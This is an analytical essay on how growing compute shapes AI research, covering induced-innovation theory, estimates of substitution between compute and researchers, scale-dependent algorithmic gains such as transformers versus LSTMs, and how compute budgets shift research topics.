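The pharmaceutical industry offers a test of the market-size effect alone. Acemoglu and Linn, in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the ageing of the American population, which enlarged the market for some kinds of drug and shrank it for others regardless of what drug companies did. When the potential market for a category of drug grew by 1 per cent, the number of new drugs in that category rose by 4 to 6 per cent. Some of these were generics, but the number of new non-generic drugs rose too. The study doesn't test the role of σ, because it has only one kind of input, patients who need a drug.

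Hanlon's *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (2015) tested the theory with two inputs, American and Indian cotton. Before the American Civil War, the southern states grew roughly three-quarters of the cotton that British mills used. When the Union navy blockaded southern ports in 1861, the mills had to switch to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres and contained more dirt and seed. The war made Indian cotton abundant relative to American cotton for reasons unrelated to British inventors.

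The online supplement to Hanlon's paper tracks the blockade through the gap between the prices of one grade of cotton in New Orleans and Liverpool. New Orleans was inside the blockaded area until April 1862. Hanlon used British patents to see how inventors responded, and found that they turned to machines for removing seeds, opening and cleaning the compressed cotton, and combing the fibres, the stages at which Indian cotton caused the most problems.

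The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton then recovered to its pre-war level, even though its relative supply was larger than before. Hanlon reads this as support for strong bias. In the table above, a relative price that falls and then returns to its starting level corresponds to σ = 2, so the result is at the threshold for strong bias.

This is better evidence of cause than the farm records, and it shows inventors moving toward an abundant input within a few years. But Indian and American cotton were two grades of one raw material, and a mill could spin either. Compute can't replace researchers or text as easily, so the cotton result supports the mechanism but doesn't establish the value of σ for AI. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu finds that results from several other fields also fit the theory, though none of those fields is machine learning.

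### What compute combines with

Acemoglu's σ measures how easily one input can substitute for another in making a product. Training an AI model combines compute with data, while developing a new method combines experiment compute with researchers' labour. These are different production functions, so σ may differ between them.

For data, the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives a rough guide. Its error terms for parameters and for data add together, and reducing one does nothing to remove the other. If both exponents equal $\alpha$, the removable error has the form of Acemoglu's production function with

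$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1+\alpha}$$

Hoffmann's estimates of the two exponents, 0.34 and 0.28, put σ between 0.75 and 0.78. Strictly, this is the elasticity between parameters and data, but parameters can loosely represent compute because a developer who has run out of new text can still use extra compute to train a larger model.

With σ at about 0.76, a fourfold increase in compute relative to data would lead researchers to augment data, and $A_Z/A_L$ would fall by a little over a quarter. Weak bias can be very small when σ is close to 1, and here the new technology would raise the relative marginal product of compute by only about a tenth.

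Some evidence suggests that researchers did go in this direction. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and others, who argue that most algorithmic progress has been data-augmenting, and Beren Millidge's essay "Most algorithmic progress is data progress". Both would fit a σ below 1, but they would fit equally well if improvements in data were easier to find, the alternative Ahmad warned about. Developers can also use compute to make data, by having a model write or filter text, and the more they do this, the more easily compute replaces data. Hardly any public estimates exist of what laboratories spend on data, so the model's link between research and spending cannot be tested here.

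If $L$ is researchers' labour, how quickly compute has become relatively abundant depends on the measure of compute and the estimate of staff growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier laboratories has recently grown two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. Together these imply that compute per employee has grown by 10 to 65 per cent a year. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which implies growth of 70 to 150 per cent per employee. At these rates, a fourfold change like the one in the example takes anywhere from a year and a half to more than a decade.

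### Can researchers replace compute?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made what they describe as the first empirical estimate of σ between researchers' labour and experiment compute. They wanted to know whether AI systems that did researchers' work could speed up progress without more chips. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits what researchers can achieve, however many there are. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives an example that corresponds to σ = 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers speeds up software progress only about 30-fold.

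Whitfill and Wu start from a laboratory that minimises its costs. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, the laboratory uses more compute per researcher, and σ determines how much more:

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

Here $K$ is experiment compute, $H$ the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute. They fitted this to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

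They doubted that an arithmetic operation was the right unit, however. As models grow, a researcher may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. So in an alternative version they replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models,

$$E = x\,\frac{K}{T}$$

where $T$ is training compute and $x$ allows for what researchers can infer from smaller runs. If they can extrapolate reliably from runs a thousandth of the full size, $x$ is 1,000. In the regression this adds the logarithm of $T$ as a second explanatory variable. The estimate of σ became −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

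| Sample or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The estimates conflict because an operation became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, while a frontier-sized experiment came to use so many more operations that its price rose faster than wages. Over the same period, wages became a smaller share of research costs and compute a larger one. If compute is priced per operation, its share grew as it got cheaper, which implies that buyers were replacing other inputs with it and σ is above 1. But its share grew despite a rising price if the unit is an experiment, which implies that buyers couldn't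 easily do without it and σ is below 1.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no series for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. By another estimate, mentioned earlier, OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the 2.58 if the true ratio stayed constant, because the regression constant would absorb the error, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption is a bigger problem for the experiment version. If $K$ is always a third of $T$, then $E$ never changes, and the regression is supposed to measure how laboratories substitute for an input whose quantity is fixed by assumption. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

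They describe their checks as giving similar results throughout. But the direction of research depends on whether σ is above or below 1, and calculating compute prices differently moves the higher estimate to the other side of 1.

The data also mix substitution with innovation, the problem Temin raised about American factories. Whitfill and Wu assume that the weight of compute in research stayed constant for ten years. If researchers were developing methods that relied more on compute during that time, laboratories would have added more compute per researcher than substitution alone explains, and the estimate would be too high. In Acemoglu's model, once research has fully adjusted, the slope of this regression is $1/(2-\sigma)$ rather than σ. A slope of 2.58 then implies a σ of about 1.6, which is high enough for the inputs to be substitutes but too low for strong bias.

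Other evidence doesn't settle the question either. Compute per researcher has risen by orders of magnitude since 2014. If σ were close to zero when compute is measured in operations, the extra compute would have added almost nothing to research, and laboratories would have been unlikely to buy it. This is weaker evidence against a near-zero σ when compute is measured in experiments, because the number of frontier-sized runs per researcher has changed much less. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate, which favours measuring compute in experiments.

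Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest that laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. A cheaper alternative is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also argue that experiments would now add more than further analysis of existing data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that experiment compute may be a strong complement to research labour, but leaves the resulting bottleneck out of its model.

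### How compute can be both abundant and scarce

Laboratories have more compute every year and pay less for each operation, yet they commonly describe compute as scarce. The two kinds of price in Whitfill and Wu's study, the price of an operation and the price of a frontier-size experiment, explain much of this. Suppose the price of an operation falls by 30 per cent in a year while the largest training run grows fivefold. The run now costs 3.5 times as much. If the laboratory's compute for experiments grows 3.3-fold, in line with the world's chip stock, it can run only two-thirds as many frontier-size experiments as the year before. If its staff has also doubled, each researcher can run only a third as many.

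Such a laboratory has too little compute by this year's standards, though the same amount would have been plenty last year, and it has also found new uses for compute. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. That growth reduced the share left for experiments and training.

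Market prices can also understate scarcity. A laboratory that can't get all the chips it wants at the going rate values an extra chip at more than that rate. Whitfill and Wu used rental rates for chips, but they note that Nvidia dominates the market.

Strong bias would produce the same complaint for a different reason. If σ were above 2, methods developed for abundant compute would raise the value of compute by more than the extra supply lowered it, so laboratories would want compute more urgently the more they had. In the working-paper version of *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, Acemoglu (2005) explains that this can happen when some people choose the technology and others choose the amount of each input. A single laboratory that makes both choices to maximise its profit will still buy less compute when the price rises. Strong bias is more plausible across a whole industry, where each laboratory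 benefits from methods others have published.

How researchers respond to growing compute depends on whether they can learn enough from small runs. If they can, compute is an abundant input for them, and the model predicts research that makes use of it. If they need frontier-sized runs and have no substitute for them, experiments are the scarce input. The price effect then dominates, and researchers have reason to get more out of each run, for instance by learning to predict the results of large runs from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's notation, they would be raising $x$, which the study treats as fixed. The model therefore implies that a period of growing compute could encourage research on large models and research on getting more out of each experiment at the same time, but nobody has tested this.

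### Where the model fits AI badly

In Acemoglu's model, inventors sell machines to many competing firms. This fairly describes Lancashire, where specialised machine-makers equipped the cotton mills. Acemoglu needs this separation between inventors and users to avoid the problem of increasing returns in Kennedy's model. The leading AI laboratories lack it, because they use the methods they invent in their own training runs and often keep them secret.

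The market for a machine is everyone who might buy it, but the market for a secret method is only the compute of the laboratory that found it. Suppose a method saves 10 per cent of compute and the world spends $100 billion a year on training. An inventor who could license it to everyone might hope for a share of $10 billion. A laboratory that accounts for 5 per cent of the spending, and keeps the method to itself, saves $500 million. Concentrating the same total compute in fewer laboratories would strengthen the market-size effect for each of them. When researchers publish a method, everyone can use it but the inventors can't charge for it, so the profits that drive innovation in the model disappear.

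Laboratories also have aims other than current profit. Cunningham and colleagues note that money raised on investors' expectations, more than revenue, funds most of the laboratories' spending. A laboratory that wants the most capable model in the world cares much more about methods that work in its largest run than about savings on the thousands of smaller jobs that use the rest of its chips. The relevant quantity of compute may then be the amount used in that one run. That would strengthen the incentive to develop methods for large scale, but this argument adds to Acemoglu's theory and does not follow from it.

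The model takes the supplies of both inputs as given, and its long-run formula describes the case where $Z/L$ changes once and then stays constant while research adjusts. In AI the ratio changes every year, partly because laboratories buy more compute when their methods work well. By the time researchers have developed methods suited to one budget, laboratories may be planning for one several times larger. A researcher starting a two-year project therefore has to consider how much compute will be available when it ends, which today's ratio of compute to data or staff predicts poorly.

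## Algorithms whose gains grow with compute

The argument's second premise is that some methods gain more as compute grows. This is easiest to check in ordinary software. A program that sorts a list of $n$ items by comparing every item with every other takes roughly $n^2$ steps. Merge sort, which sorts small pieces of the list and joins them, takes about $n \log_2 n$. For 1,000 items, merge sort takes about 10,000 steps instead of a million, or 100 times fewer. For 1,000,000 items, it takes about 50,000 times fewer.

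Faster machines therefore make merge sort more valuable. Someone who uses the old method and buys a computer a million times faster can sort 1,000,000 items in the time that 1,000 used to take. Switching to merge sort would have cut the work by a factor of 100 for 1,000 items, and it cuts the work by a factor of 50,000 for 1,000,000 items, even though the algorithm is the same.

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) measured this effect across computer science. They used 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to identify 113 families of algorithms, each containing the exact methods for solving one problem. For 110 of the families, they divided the number of operations the first method needed by the number the best method needs, then converted that ratio into a yearly rate of improvement. They compared these rates with the improvement in computer chips.

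| Problem size | Median improvement a year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

All three rows describe the same discoveries. In nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, total improvement was 15× for 100 items and about 4 million× for 100 million items. But nearly half of the families barely improved, even on large problems.

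These gains come from formulas for the number of steps, which can mislead because they leave out constant factors. Some matrix multiplication methods published since 1990 have excellent formulas but constants so large that nobody uses them. But when Sherry and Thompson reconstructed full step counts for about two-thirds of the families, the improvements were nearly the same. They excluded approximate methods, and neural network training is approximate, so their rates do not carry over to AI. No formula predicts the loss of a new network design, so researchers have to train models of several sizes to find out whether its advantage grows.

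### The gain as a function of compute

If a method's advantage varies with scale, a single figure such as "3×" describes it at only one scale. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the compute-equivalent gain as a function, $f(C)$. If the old method reaches a certain loss with compute $C$, and the new method reaches the same loss with compute $C/f(C)$, then the gain at $C$ is $f(C)$.

The shape of $f$ follows from the two methods' scaling laws. Let the loss above the irreducible minimum $E$ fall as a power of compute, with exponent $\alpha$ for the old method and $\beta$ for the new one:

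$$L_{\text{old}} - E = aC^{-\alpha}, \qquad L_{\text{new}} - E = bC^{-\beta}$$

Setting the old method's loss at $C$ equal to the new method's loss at $C/f$ gives

$$aC^{-\alpha} = b\left(\frac{C}{f}\right)^{-\beta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If the exponents are equal, $C$ is raised to the power zero, so the gain is the same at every budget. If $\beta$ is larger, the new method's loss falls faster and the gain keeps growing. If $\beta$ is smaller, the gain shrinks, and a method that helps small models eventually harms large ones.

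If $\alpha/\beta = 0.75$, the gain grows as $C^{0.25}$, so a ten-thousandfold increase in compute multiplies it by ten. If the two methods perform equally at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the new one is 10 times as efficient when the old one would use $10^{20}$ FLOP, and 100 times as efficient when the old one would use $10^{24}$. With compute growing 4.1× a year, the gain grows by a factor of $4.1^{0.25}$, or about 1.42, each year. An analyst who compared each year's models with the old method would therefore report algorithmic progress of about 42 per cent a year, even if researchers had stopped inventing new methods.

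In this calculation $C$ is the compute that the old method would have used. Once developers have switched, what anyone observes is the compute of the new runs, $K = C/f$. Rewriting the gain in terms of $K$ gives

$$f \propto K^{\,\beta/\alpha - 1}$$

which is $K^{1/3}$ in the example. If the new runs grow 4.1× a year, the measured gain grows about 1.60× a year. The old method would need about 6.6 times as much compute each year to keep up, and 6.6 divided by 4.1 is 1.6.

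### Small changes to the transformer

Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions made up the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had extrapolated for language models. They began with ablations, experiments in which they replaced one component of a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

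Most of the changes had little effect. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving normalisation, which keeps the network's internal values in a steady range, to an earlier point in each layer. AdamW, the current standard method for adjusting parameters, was 1.67 times as efficient as the simpler SGD. Rotary encoding, a newer way to represent each token's position in the text, gave a 1.44× gain, and a newer activation function, the simple formula applied to each value inside the network, gave 1.17×. Schedules for shrinking the adjustments during training differed from one another by less than 5 per cent.

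The gains also overlapped, so their combined effect was smaller than their product. In a direct comparison, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, the older design. Had the individual gains multiplied, as forecasters usually assume, it would have been 21.7 times as efficient. Four changes that researchers made to the transformer after 2017 together improved efficiency by 1.33×, while the product of their separate gains was 3.55×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of a modern network work well together, so an old part lowers efficiency more there than it did among other old parts. Multiplying gains from separate papers therefore tends to overstate progress.

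Even 21.7× is about a thousand times smaller than 22,000×. The ablations cover only some of the methods researchers invented, but published estimates for the others were far too small to explain the difference. The remaining possibility was that the gains are larger in larger models.

### LSTMs and transformers at different sizes

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size running summary, while a transformer compares each token directly with the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs on the same web text at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million parameters up to 20.5 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the transformer. They tuned the learning rate, the size of each adjustment in training, separately for each design. They also trained a "retro" transformer, with the four later changes undone, and fitted a power law to the best results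 from $10^{16}$ FLOP upward.

The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The LSTM's exponent is 0.72 times the modern transformer's, so $f(C)$ grows roughly as $C^{0.28}$ and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the compute an LSTM would use. An earlier version of the paper reported a gap of 26× at a loss of 4.4, and the fitted curves in the latest version imply about the same.

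The two transformers' exponents, 0.089 and 0.093, were so close that the paper treats the later changes as scale-invariant. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the difference would increase the gain by a factor of less than two. SGD and AdamW also scaled similarly. Gains that grew strongly with compute were therefore the exception in these experiments.

Nobody has a settled explanation for the LSTM's lower exponent. A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, which keeps thousands of processors busy. This shortens training but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so it cannot explain a gap measured in FLOP. Theorists have mostly attributed the exponent in scaling laws to the data, which would leave little room for the model's design to change it. Results from earlier experiments also conflict. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol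 in which transformers trained on speech had a steeper scaling law than LSTMs, and work by Bansal and others that found little difference between transformers and a mixed design.

### A rule for dividing compute

The other strongly scale-dependent change was a rule for allocating training compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how developers should divide a growing compute budget, $C$, between a larger model and more data. They recommended using most of the increase for a larger model, with parameters growing as $C^{0.73}$ and data as $C^{0.27}$. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who developed the Chinchilla model, found that parameters and data should grow about equally. Later researchers traced the error in the 2020 estimate partly to the small size of the experiments behind it.

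Gundlach and colleagues estimated the gain from this change without training models. They assumed that Hoffmann's scaling law is correct, calculated the loss a developer would get by following Kaplan's rule, and then calculated the least compute that would reach the same loss if it were divided optimally between model size and training data. By their formula, correcting Kaplan's rule reduces the compute needed by about 2.6× at $10^{16}$ FLOP but saves almost nothing at $10^{19}$, close to the sizes he had studied. Above that, the saving grows with scale, to about 3.4× at $10^{22}$ FLOP, 7× at $10^{23}$ and 18× at $10^{24}$.

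The correction became more valuable as budgets grew, because models built by the old rule would have been further and further from the right size for their data.

### The total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results by extending the fitted curves to the compute that a typical notable model used in each year, according to a trend estimated by Epoch AI. In the latest version of the paper, the total gain by 2023 is 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes contribute a factor of about 1,270, or 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and everything else contributes a factor of 2.65. The latter is almost exactly the product of the 1.33× measured for small changes to the transformer and the 2× taken from other studies for mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network.

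Gundlach and colleagues have changed their estimate of the total between versions. In an earlier version they put it at 6,930× for the same period, a figure they repeat in their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. In that version they also extended the calculation to 2025 and got 21,400×. The scale-dependent share stayed near 90 per cent throughout. The remaining factor of six or seven between 3,360× and the 22,000× they set out to explain could come from better data, other inventions or error in either estimate.

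The 88 per cent is the share of progress that came from methods whose gains vary with compute, not the share that growing compute caused. Some of that progress did not depend on growing compute, because the transformer was already several times as efficient as the LSTM in small models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, uses the earlier figures to estimate how much growing compute contributed. With compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP, the gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155× instead of 21,400×, or about half as much on a logarithmic scale. The other half came from running the same methods on more compute, which is the realisation effect. The split would differ at another fixed budget, and nearly all of the 155× comes from one invention, the transformer.

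### Why the reference algorithm matters

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if a developer trained the same mixture-of-experts transformer design every year, each time with several times more compute, its gain over an LSTM would grow by 63 per cent a year. That is close to the 60 per cent in the example above, where the new method's compute grew 4.1× a year. The design's gain over an ordinary (dense) transformer would stay at 2×, so measured progress against that baseline would be zero.

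Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. The 63 per cent measures how quickly a laboratory that had stayed with LSTMs would be falling behind, while the zero measures improvement over the transformers developers already have. Measured against transformers built by Kaplan's rule, the rate would change from year to year, because the compute wasted by following that mistaken rule varies with scale.

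This affects any estimate that covers a long period. Many of the models in Ho and colleagues' data are older than the transformer, and their formula makes efficiency depend only on the date, so it would attribute gains from growing compute to the passing of time. A forecaster who extends the trend then expects future methods to keep improving on today's at the same rate, although part of the trend may only reflect how poorly LSTMs would perform at sizes where nobody trains them.

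Researchers could avoid the problem by comparing each year's methods only with the previous year's, at the size of that year's models, but the results would still depend on the chosen size. Two laboratories that replaced LSTMs with transformers in the same month would record different amounts of progress if one used small models and the other used large ones.

### How reliable the extrapolation is

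The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and the final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. By the usual approximation, the largest runs used roughly $10^{17}$ FLOP. The curves must be extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach the compute that Epoch AI's trend gives for 2023. That trend is well below the compute used for the largest models. It reaches only $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP in 2025, less than GPT-3 used in 2020. If the exponents hold, the largest models gained more than the paper estimates.

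Over such a distance, small errors in the exponents can change the total greatly. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by making the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25 per cent larger or smaller. When they held the measured losses at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total for 2023 ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they let those losses change too, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×. The first range is more informative because it agrees with what they observed in small models, but its ends still differ by a factor of 74. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the measured progress in all these cases, so their share is much more certain than the total.

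The statistical errors on the exponents are at most 0.001. A larger source of doubt is that the LSTM may have been tuned less well than the transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and hardly any time on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might raise the LSTM's exponent. Something similar happened with SGD, which researchers long considered much worse than Adam for training transformers, until others found settings that nearly closed the gap.

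Gundlach and colleagues took some care with the LSTM. They tried adding a second layer, which made it worse, and they dropped a standard technique for small datasets, since the LSTM's loss in a test was 5.9 without it and 6.5 with it. But they used a basic LSTM of the kind available in 2012 and left out variants developed after 2018. Following older practice, they also passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, although each training text had 128. This may have kept the LSTM from learning longer connections between words, which the transformer could learn directly.

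The gains from some methods that the paper treats as constant may also vary with scale. Forethought cites two studies that put the gain from mixture-of-experts well above 2×, one at 7× for $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other at 20× for $10^{20}$ FLOP. Both found that the gain increases with compute. The gain from filtering training data may instead shrink. Another study Forethought cites found that it falls as compute grows, until a developer with enough compute does best to filter nothing. Counting mixture-of-experts as scale-dependent would raise the 88 per cent, while a shrinking gain from filtering data would make progress slower for large models than for small ones.

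Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, although better data could also explain part of the progress. Their experiments also covered only pre-training. The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models rewards correct answers, so a model that almost never finds one has little to learn from. Forethought thinks such training probably works better at larger scale for this reason, but acknowledges that nobody has measured how its gain changes with compute.

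### Earlier evidence from other methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already divided methods into compute-dependent ones, whose main benefits appear at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at any scale. They used published results to estimate the gains from seven methods. The compute-dependent group included the transformer (20× to 50×), mixture-of-experts (7× to 11×) and sparse attention (4.8× to 7×), in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. The two compute-independent methods with a measurable saving in FLOP, rotary encoding and layer normalisation, each gave a gain of about 1.7×.

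Josephson, who worked on the study, credits compute-dependent methods with perhaps 99 per cent of the historical gain. If the surveyed gains multiply, these methods account for 86 to 89 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, which matches the later result. The match is weak confirmation because the ablations showed that gains overlap, and Sanderson and colleagues assigned several of the labels by judgement. For example, they classed multi-query attention, which lets parts of the network share stored information, as compute-dependent mainly because it makes large models more efficient to run after training. Its estimated gain in training was 1×, meaning no improvement.

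The estimate for the transformer is more useful because it provides a check on the extrapolation from small models. Sanderson and colleagues took it from the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer and compared it with the best translation systems of the day. According to Forethought, the first version of the LSTM study extrapolated a gain of about 91× at the compute used in that paper, roughly two to five times the translation estimate. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the tasks differed and the rival translation systems were not all LSTMs. But both are well above the 7.9× found in the smallest models, as expected if the gain grows with compute.

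Sanderson and colleagues also trained their own models at two sizes, about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps each. A gain below 1 means the method needed more compute than the baseline.

| Method | Class | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |
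| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Layer normalisation, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |

FlashAttention, in the last row, rearranges the calculation to suit the memory of graphics processors, and mainly saves time rather than FLOP. Sanderson and colleagues say the results validate their division. The two compute-dependent methods did improve with model size, though neither gain rose above 1. But the supposedly compute-independent gains fell, and the combined gain dropped by nearly half when the model doubled in size. If that trend continued, these methods would soon be useless in large models, yet developers of large models use all of them. The drop more likely came from the fixed number of training steps, which gave the larger model less data per parameter and left both models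 well short of full training.

The reported figures also conflict with each other. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline. By the study's definition, each should therefore have a gain of at least 1, but the table lists lower values. Because of this inconsistency and because only two model sizes were tested, the experiments provide little evidence about the shape of any method's $f(C)$.

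### Slopes in benchmark scores

Loss is only a proxy for what a model can do, so it would help to see the same pattern in test results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute keeps one slope, $k$. If better algorithms changed the slope from $k_1$ to $k_2$, the algebra used for loss would give

$$f(C) \propto C^{\,1-k_1/k_2}$$

The paper estimates $k$ for three generations of Llama, Meta's family of language models, and finds 0.18 for the first, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. If the increase from 0.18 to 0.20 were real, Llama 2's gain over the first Llama would be about 2.5 times as large at $10^{25}$ FLOP as at $10^{21}$. The drop to 0.12 would mean that Llama 3.1's advantage over Llama 2 shrinks with scale. However, each slope is estimated from only four models, and the paper doubts the 0.12 estimate, so the differences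 may be noise.

The choice of slope still affects the estimated speed of progress. If the slope is flatter, compute explains less of the improvement and algorithms explain more. Llama 2's slope implies that the compute needed for a given capability fell 4× a year, while Llama 3.1's implies 20×. The paper's central estimate, based on the average slope, is 6×, with a range of 1× to 50×. Because the slopes are so uncertain, almost all the evidence that gains grow with compute still comes from pre-training loss.

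### From larger gains to the choice of research

That evidence supports the second premise, at least for the transformer and the rule for dividing compute, and shows that the realisation effect can be large. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the LSTM experiments, suggests that compute scaling may drive apparent algorithmic progress more than many small innovations do.

Evidence of induced innovation has to come from the choices researchers made, because the experiments cannot show why anyone looked for methods that gain from scale. The transformer's $f(C)$ would have the same shape whether its inventors had expected budgets to grow a thousandfold, had only wanted a better translation system for the machines they had, or had found the architecture by chance.

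## How larger compute budgets change what researchers work on

The argument's third premise is that researchers respond to the payoff from compute-using research. Larger budgets could influence what they study through the value of savings, the ability to test large methods, the design of chips and the engineering behind big clusters. Only the first of these requires researchers to think about budgets. The others can turn a field toward large-scale methods regardless of what its members intend, because other kinds of work fail or can't be tested.

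### Savings on a larger run

Developing a method often costs about the same whatever the size of the training run it improves, while the saving grows with the run. A project is worth doing if

$$sB > F$$

where $s$ is the fraction of compute it saves, $B$ is what the developer expects to spend on runs that use it, and $F$ is the cost of the research. Suppose a team can spend $1 million on a small improvement that saves 10 per cent, or $20 million on a redesign that saves 40 per cent. If the developer plans $20 million of training, the small improvement gains $1 million after costs and the redesign loses $12 million. With $100 million of training, the small improvement gains $9 million and the redesign $20 million.

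A bigger budget can therefore change which project a laboratory chooses even when neither method's gain depends on scale. If the redesign also works better on large models, the laboratory has even more reason to choose it. But the formula counts saved compute as a benefit, and it predicts more work on efficiency as budgets grow.

Direct evidence that compute budgets change what researchers work on would be internal records showing that laboratories rank projects by how much they would save on a planned training run, and change the ranking when the plan changes. Rankings that stayed the same would be evidence against it. Published papers are a poor substitute for these records. For example, in *Convolutional Neural Networks at Constrained Time Cost* (2014), He and Sun looked for the best network that would run within a fixed time, even though image networks had been getting larger in the two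 years since AlexNet. Their design was 20 per cent faster than AlexNet and had a top-5 error rate of 11.8 per cent, against AlexNet's 16.0 per cent. Their stated reason was that engineers building commercial products often face a time limit.

This shows that growing compute did not lead everyone to work on larger models. It does not refute the formula, because a company that runs a network millions of times has a large $B$ even if training took little compute.

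### Who can test a large method

A team that cannot train large models cannot show that a method works on them, so it may reasonably study something else. If so, we would expect teams with little compute to leave the topics where compute use is rising fastest.

In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted words such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts of about 1.2 million publications from the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. Where the use of such words rose by 10 per cent between 2012 and 2021, the proportion of papers from purely academic teams fell by 1.73 per cent. In language modelling, it fell by 2.76 per cent. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of the most compute-intensive notable models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent a decade later. Many researchers turned to models that companies had released.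 At NeurIPS, a leading conference, the number of papers on Google's BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

The figures are correlations, and companies may have moved into the subfields with the best commercial prospects, which also used the most compute. Compute-related words also became more common in academics' abstracts, though only about half as fast as in industry's, so not all academics were retreating from compute. Researchers with more compute may also find it easier to get published. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) reports that projects with more GPU power were more likely to reach top venues, but better-funded teams also differ in other ways.

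*The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) tried to isolate the effect of AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest, which it treated as an unforeseen shock. It used other computer science conferences to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without that victory. The largest technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than estimated, and universities ranked 201st to 300th published 14 fewer. These counts show who took part but little about what they invented. The victory also drew attention to GPUs and deep learning together, so the study cannot separate a response to compute from a response to a successful method.

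*A Causal Inference Approach for Quantifying Research Impact* (2025) estimated that deep-learning publications in natural language processing rose by 35 per cent, but its comparison around 2012 is also weak because most of the fields it compared were already on different trends before that year.

A better test would use compute that researchers receive from outside sources. The American government's NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). If teams that narrowly won an allocation changed topics while those that narrowly missed one did not, talent or commercial interest could not easily explain the difference.

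### Ideas that suit the chips

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is neural networks. By 1989 researchers had convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns across an image, and backpropagation, which works out how to adjust each parameter. Ordinary processors of the time were slow at the matrix multiplication these networks depend on, because data had to pass through a single channel between processor and memory. Special chips for neural networks existed, but there were too few customers to pay for their development.

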